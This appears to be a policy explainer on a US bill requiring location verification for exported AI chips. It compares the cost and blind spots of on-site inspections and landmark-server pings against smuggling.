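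Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Support for the measure had grown in November after news about Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the United States. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws.

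Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a June version of the text. Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little in the final negotiations. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that firms export or transfer abroad. The department could choose among several:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
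- regular statements by a trusted company, such as an American cloud firm, that it can account for all its chips
- pings from a landmark server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

These options differ greatly in strength. Like a declaration from a chemical plant, a cloud company's statement is reliable only if the company is honest and keeps good records. The Act does require the company to have continuous control of the chips, which would exclude a dealer that resells them.

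The text would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a registry of every exported chip's location and current user, and to make firms supply the information. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, as would chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A smuggler could still buy chips in America and export them without telling anyone.

The Act leaves the strictness of the rules largely to the department. The department can choose whether its final rule requires firms to report chips whose location they cannot confirm. It can also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American companies and foreign rivals are selling enough comparable chips. These grounds for a waiver resemble the "foreign availability" argument about computers in the 1990s, but the department would now have to give Congress detailed figures at least 30 days before granting one.

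### Cost, security and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that some form of location tracking is practical, but not that it can withstand a determined smuggler.

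CBO expects the Act to require 10 more officials at about $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total by 2031. It also expects the cost to private firms to be below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats such a burden as large. That estimate leaves out the cost of the tracking itself, because CBO doesn't count conditions on export licences as a new burden. It covers mainly the cost of answering the department's questions.

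Critics also fear that tracking would make chips less secure. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that it would create an "attack surface", or new ways for hackers to get in, and that attaching the Act to the defence bill has prevented a proper debate. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. This overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in the Act directs the department to require such features. The text does not stop manufacturers from adding them or limit the department's other powers.

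Supporters point out that data centres without an internet connection could choose audits instead of pings. Avoiding new hardware reduces the risk of introducing flaws, but the system then depends on existing keys, which Tee and Happel think an attacker might extract.

The industry's third worry is that foreign customers will not trust chips that report to the US government. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. If other governments share these doubts, they might buy from Huawei instead, and fewer chips would be traceable. But Transformer notes that in 2025 Chinese chips were far behind American ones in quality and scale. Computer makers made a similar prediction in the 1990s, with little evidence of lost sales.

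Supporters of tracking, such as Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, see a bigger risk in continuing to export a strategically important technology without knowing where it ends up. Whether that risk justifies the cost depends partly on how much smuggling the tracking would stop, which none of the estimates show.

### The price of checking 100,000 chips

An example can at least show what the two main methods might cost. It rests on these assumptions:

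- The 100,000 chips cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 billion in total.
- They are in 14 equally large data centres abroad, all of which admit inspectors.
- Inspectors make 84 visits a year, choosing the site at random each time.
- A visit costs either $3,000 or $50,000.
- Remote checks need between 100 and 500 landmark servers at $25,000 a year each.
- The software update costs $1 million, spread over four years.
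- Investigating alerts costs nothing.

The number of visits and the lower price come from Grunewald, who estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would cost about $2.5 million a year. Those inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The higher price is the rough average for a nuclear check. Transformer cites IAPS for the number and price of the landmark servers.

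| Method | Yearly cost | Cost per chip | Share of the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits at $3,000 | $250,000 | $2.50 | 0.007% |
| Visits at $50,000 | $4.2 million | $42 | 0.12% |
| Pings, 100 landmark servers | $2.75 million | $27.50 | 0.08% |
| Pings, 500 landmark servers | $12.75 million | $127.50 | 0.36% |
| Pings, 100 landmark servers shared by a million chips | $275,000 | $2.75 | 0.008% |

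The cost of pings hardly rises with the number of chips. With 100 landmark servers, pings become cheaper than $3,000 visits above 1.1 million chips, and with 500 servers, above 5.1 million. This may help explain why the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Infobae, found pings to be the cheapest option.

Pings could be even cheaper. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is less than 100 landmark servers would cost for one year, but the lower estimate could be right if the system used existing cloud servers, as a demonstration with H100 chips did.

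Visits become much more expensive if the chips are spread across more sites. With 14 sites, the chance that all 42 visits in six months miss a particular site is (1 − 1/14)^42, or about 4 per cent. If the same 100,000 chips were spread across 1,000 sites of 100 chips each, inspectors would need about 6,000 visits a year for the same confidence. At $3,000 a visit, that would cost $18 million a year.

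The least realistic assumption is that alerts cost nothing. If the system queried every chip once a day, it would make 36.5 million queries a year. At the alert rate for European medicines, 0.08 per cent, about 29,000 queries would raise an alert. If only one alert in 100 required a $3,000 visit, the follow-up would cost about $876,000 a year, more than three times as much as the programme of random visits. A system that raised an alert only after several missed replies would produce far fewer alerts, but it would detect real losses later.

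### Losses that each method would miss

Cost is only half of the comparison, because visits and pings fail in different situations.

| What happens to the chips | Sampled visits | Pings |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler diverts them before installation | Noticed at the next visit to the declared site | Noticed if the regulator knows they should have come online |
| Dummy servers with real stickers replace them | Missed if the inspector only reads the stickers | Noticed, because a dummy cannot sign a reply |
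| A data centre sells 1 per cent of its chips | Probably missed if the inspector tests only a few | Noticed when those chips stop replying |
| A smuggler copies their keys to devices nearby | Noticed if the inspector counts the real chips | Missed |
| They move a short distance across a border | Noticed | Possibly missed |
| They run in a data centre with no outside connection | Noticed if they are missing | Cannot be checked |
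| A forbidden customer rents them | Missed, unless the inspector examines customer records | Missed |
| They reached China before tracking began | Missed | Missed |

The third row shows why the 95 per cent in Grunewald's estimate, which assumes that a visit to the right site will reveal the loss, may be too high. Grunewald suggests that inspectors count the servers and examine a small number closely. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing and dummies make the count look right, an inspector who tests 20 chips has only an 18 per cent chance of finding a dummy. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, prosecutors describe warehouses where the real servers had already gone, so switching on almost any server there would have exposed the fraud.

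Pings would also be faster than inspections. With 14 sites and seven visits a month, inspectors would reach each site about once every two months. In the Super Micro case, servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars allegedly left within weeks. With daily pings, a chip that stopped responding would stand out quickly, though possibly not before it had crossed the border.

Avellar recommends combining the two methods, with remote checks first and inspectors or video calls for chips that fail them. In the example, random visits and a shared ping network would together cost about $525,000 a year, or 0.015 per cent of the chips' price, excluding any follow-up. The combination would still not detect a Chinese firm renting chips through a front company, because every chip would be in its declared rack and responding to pings on time.
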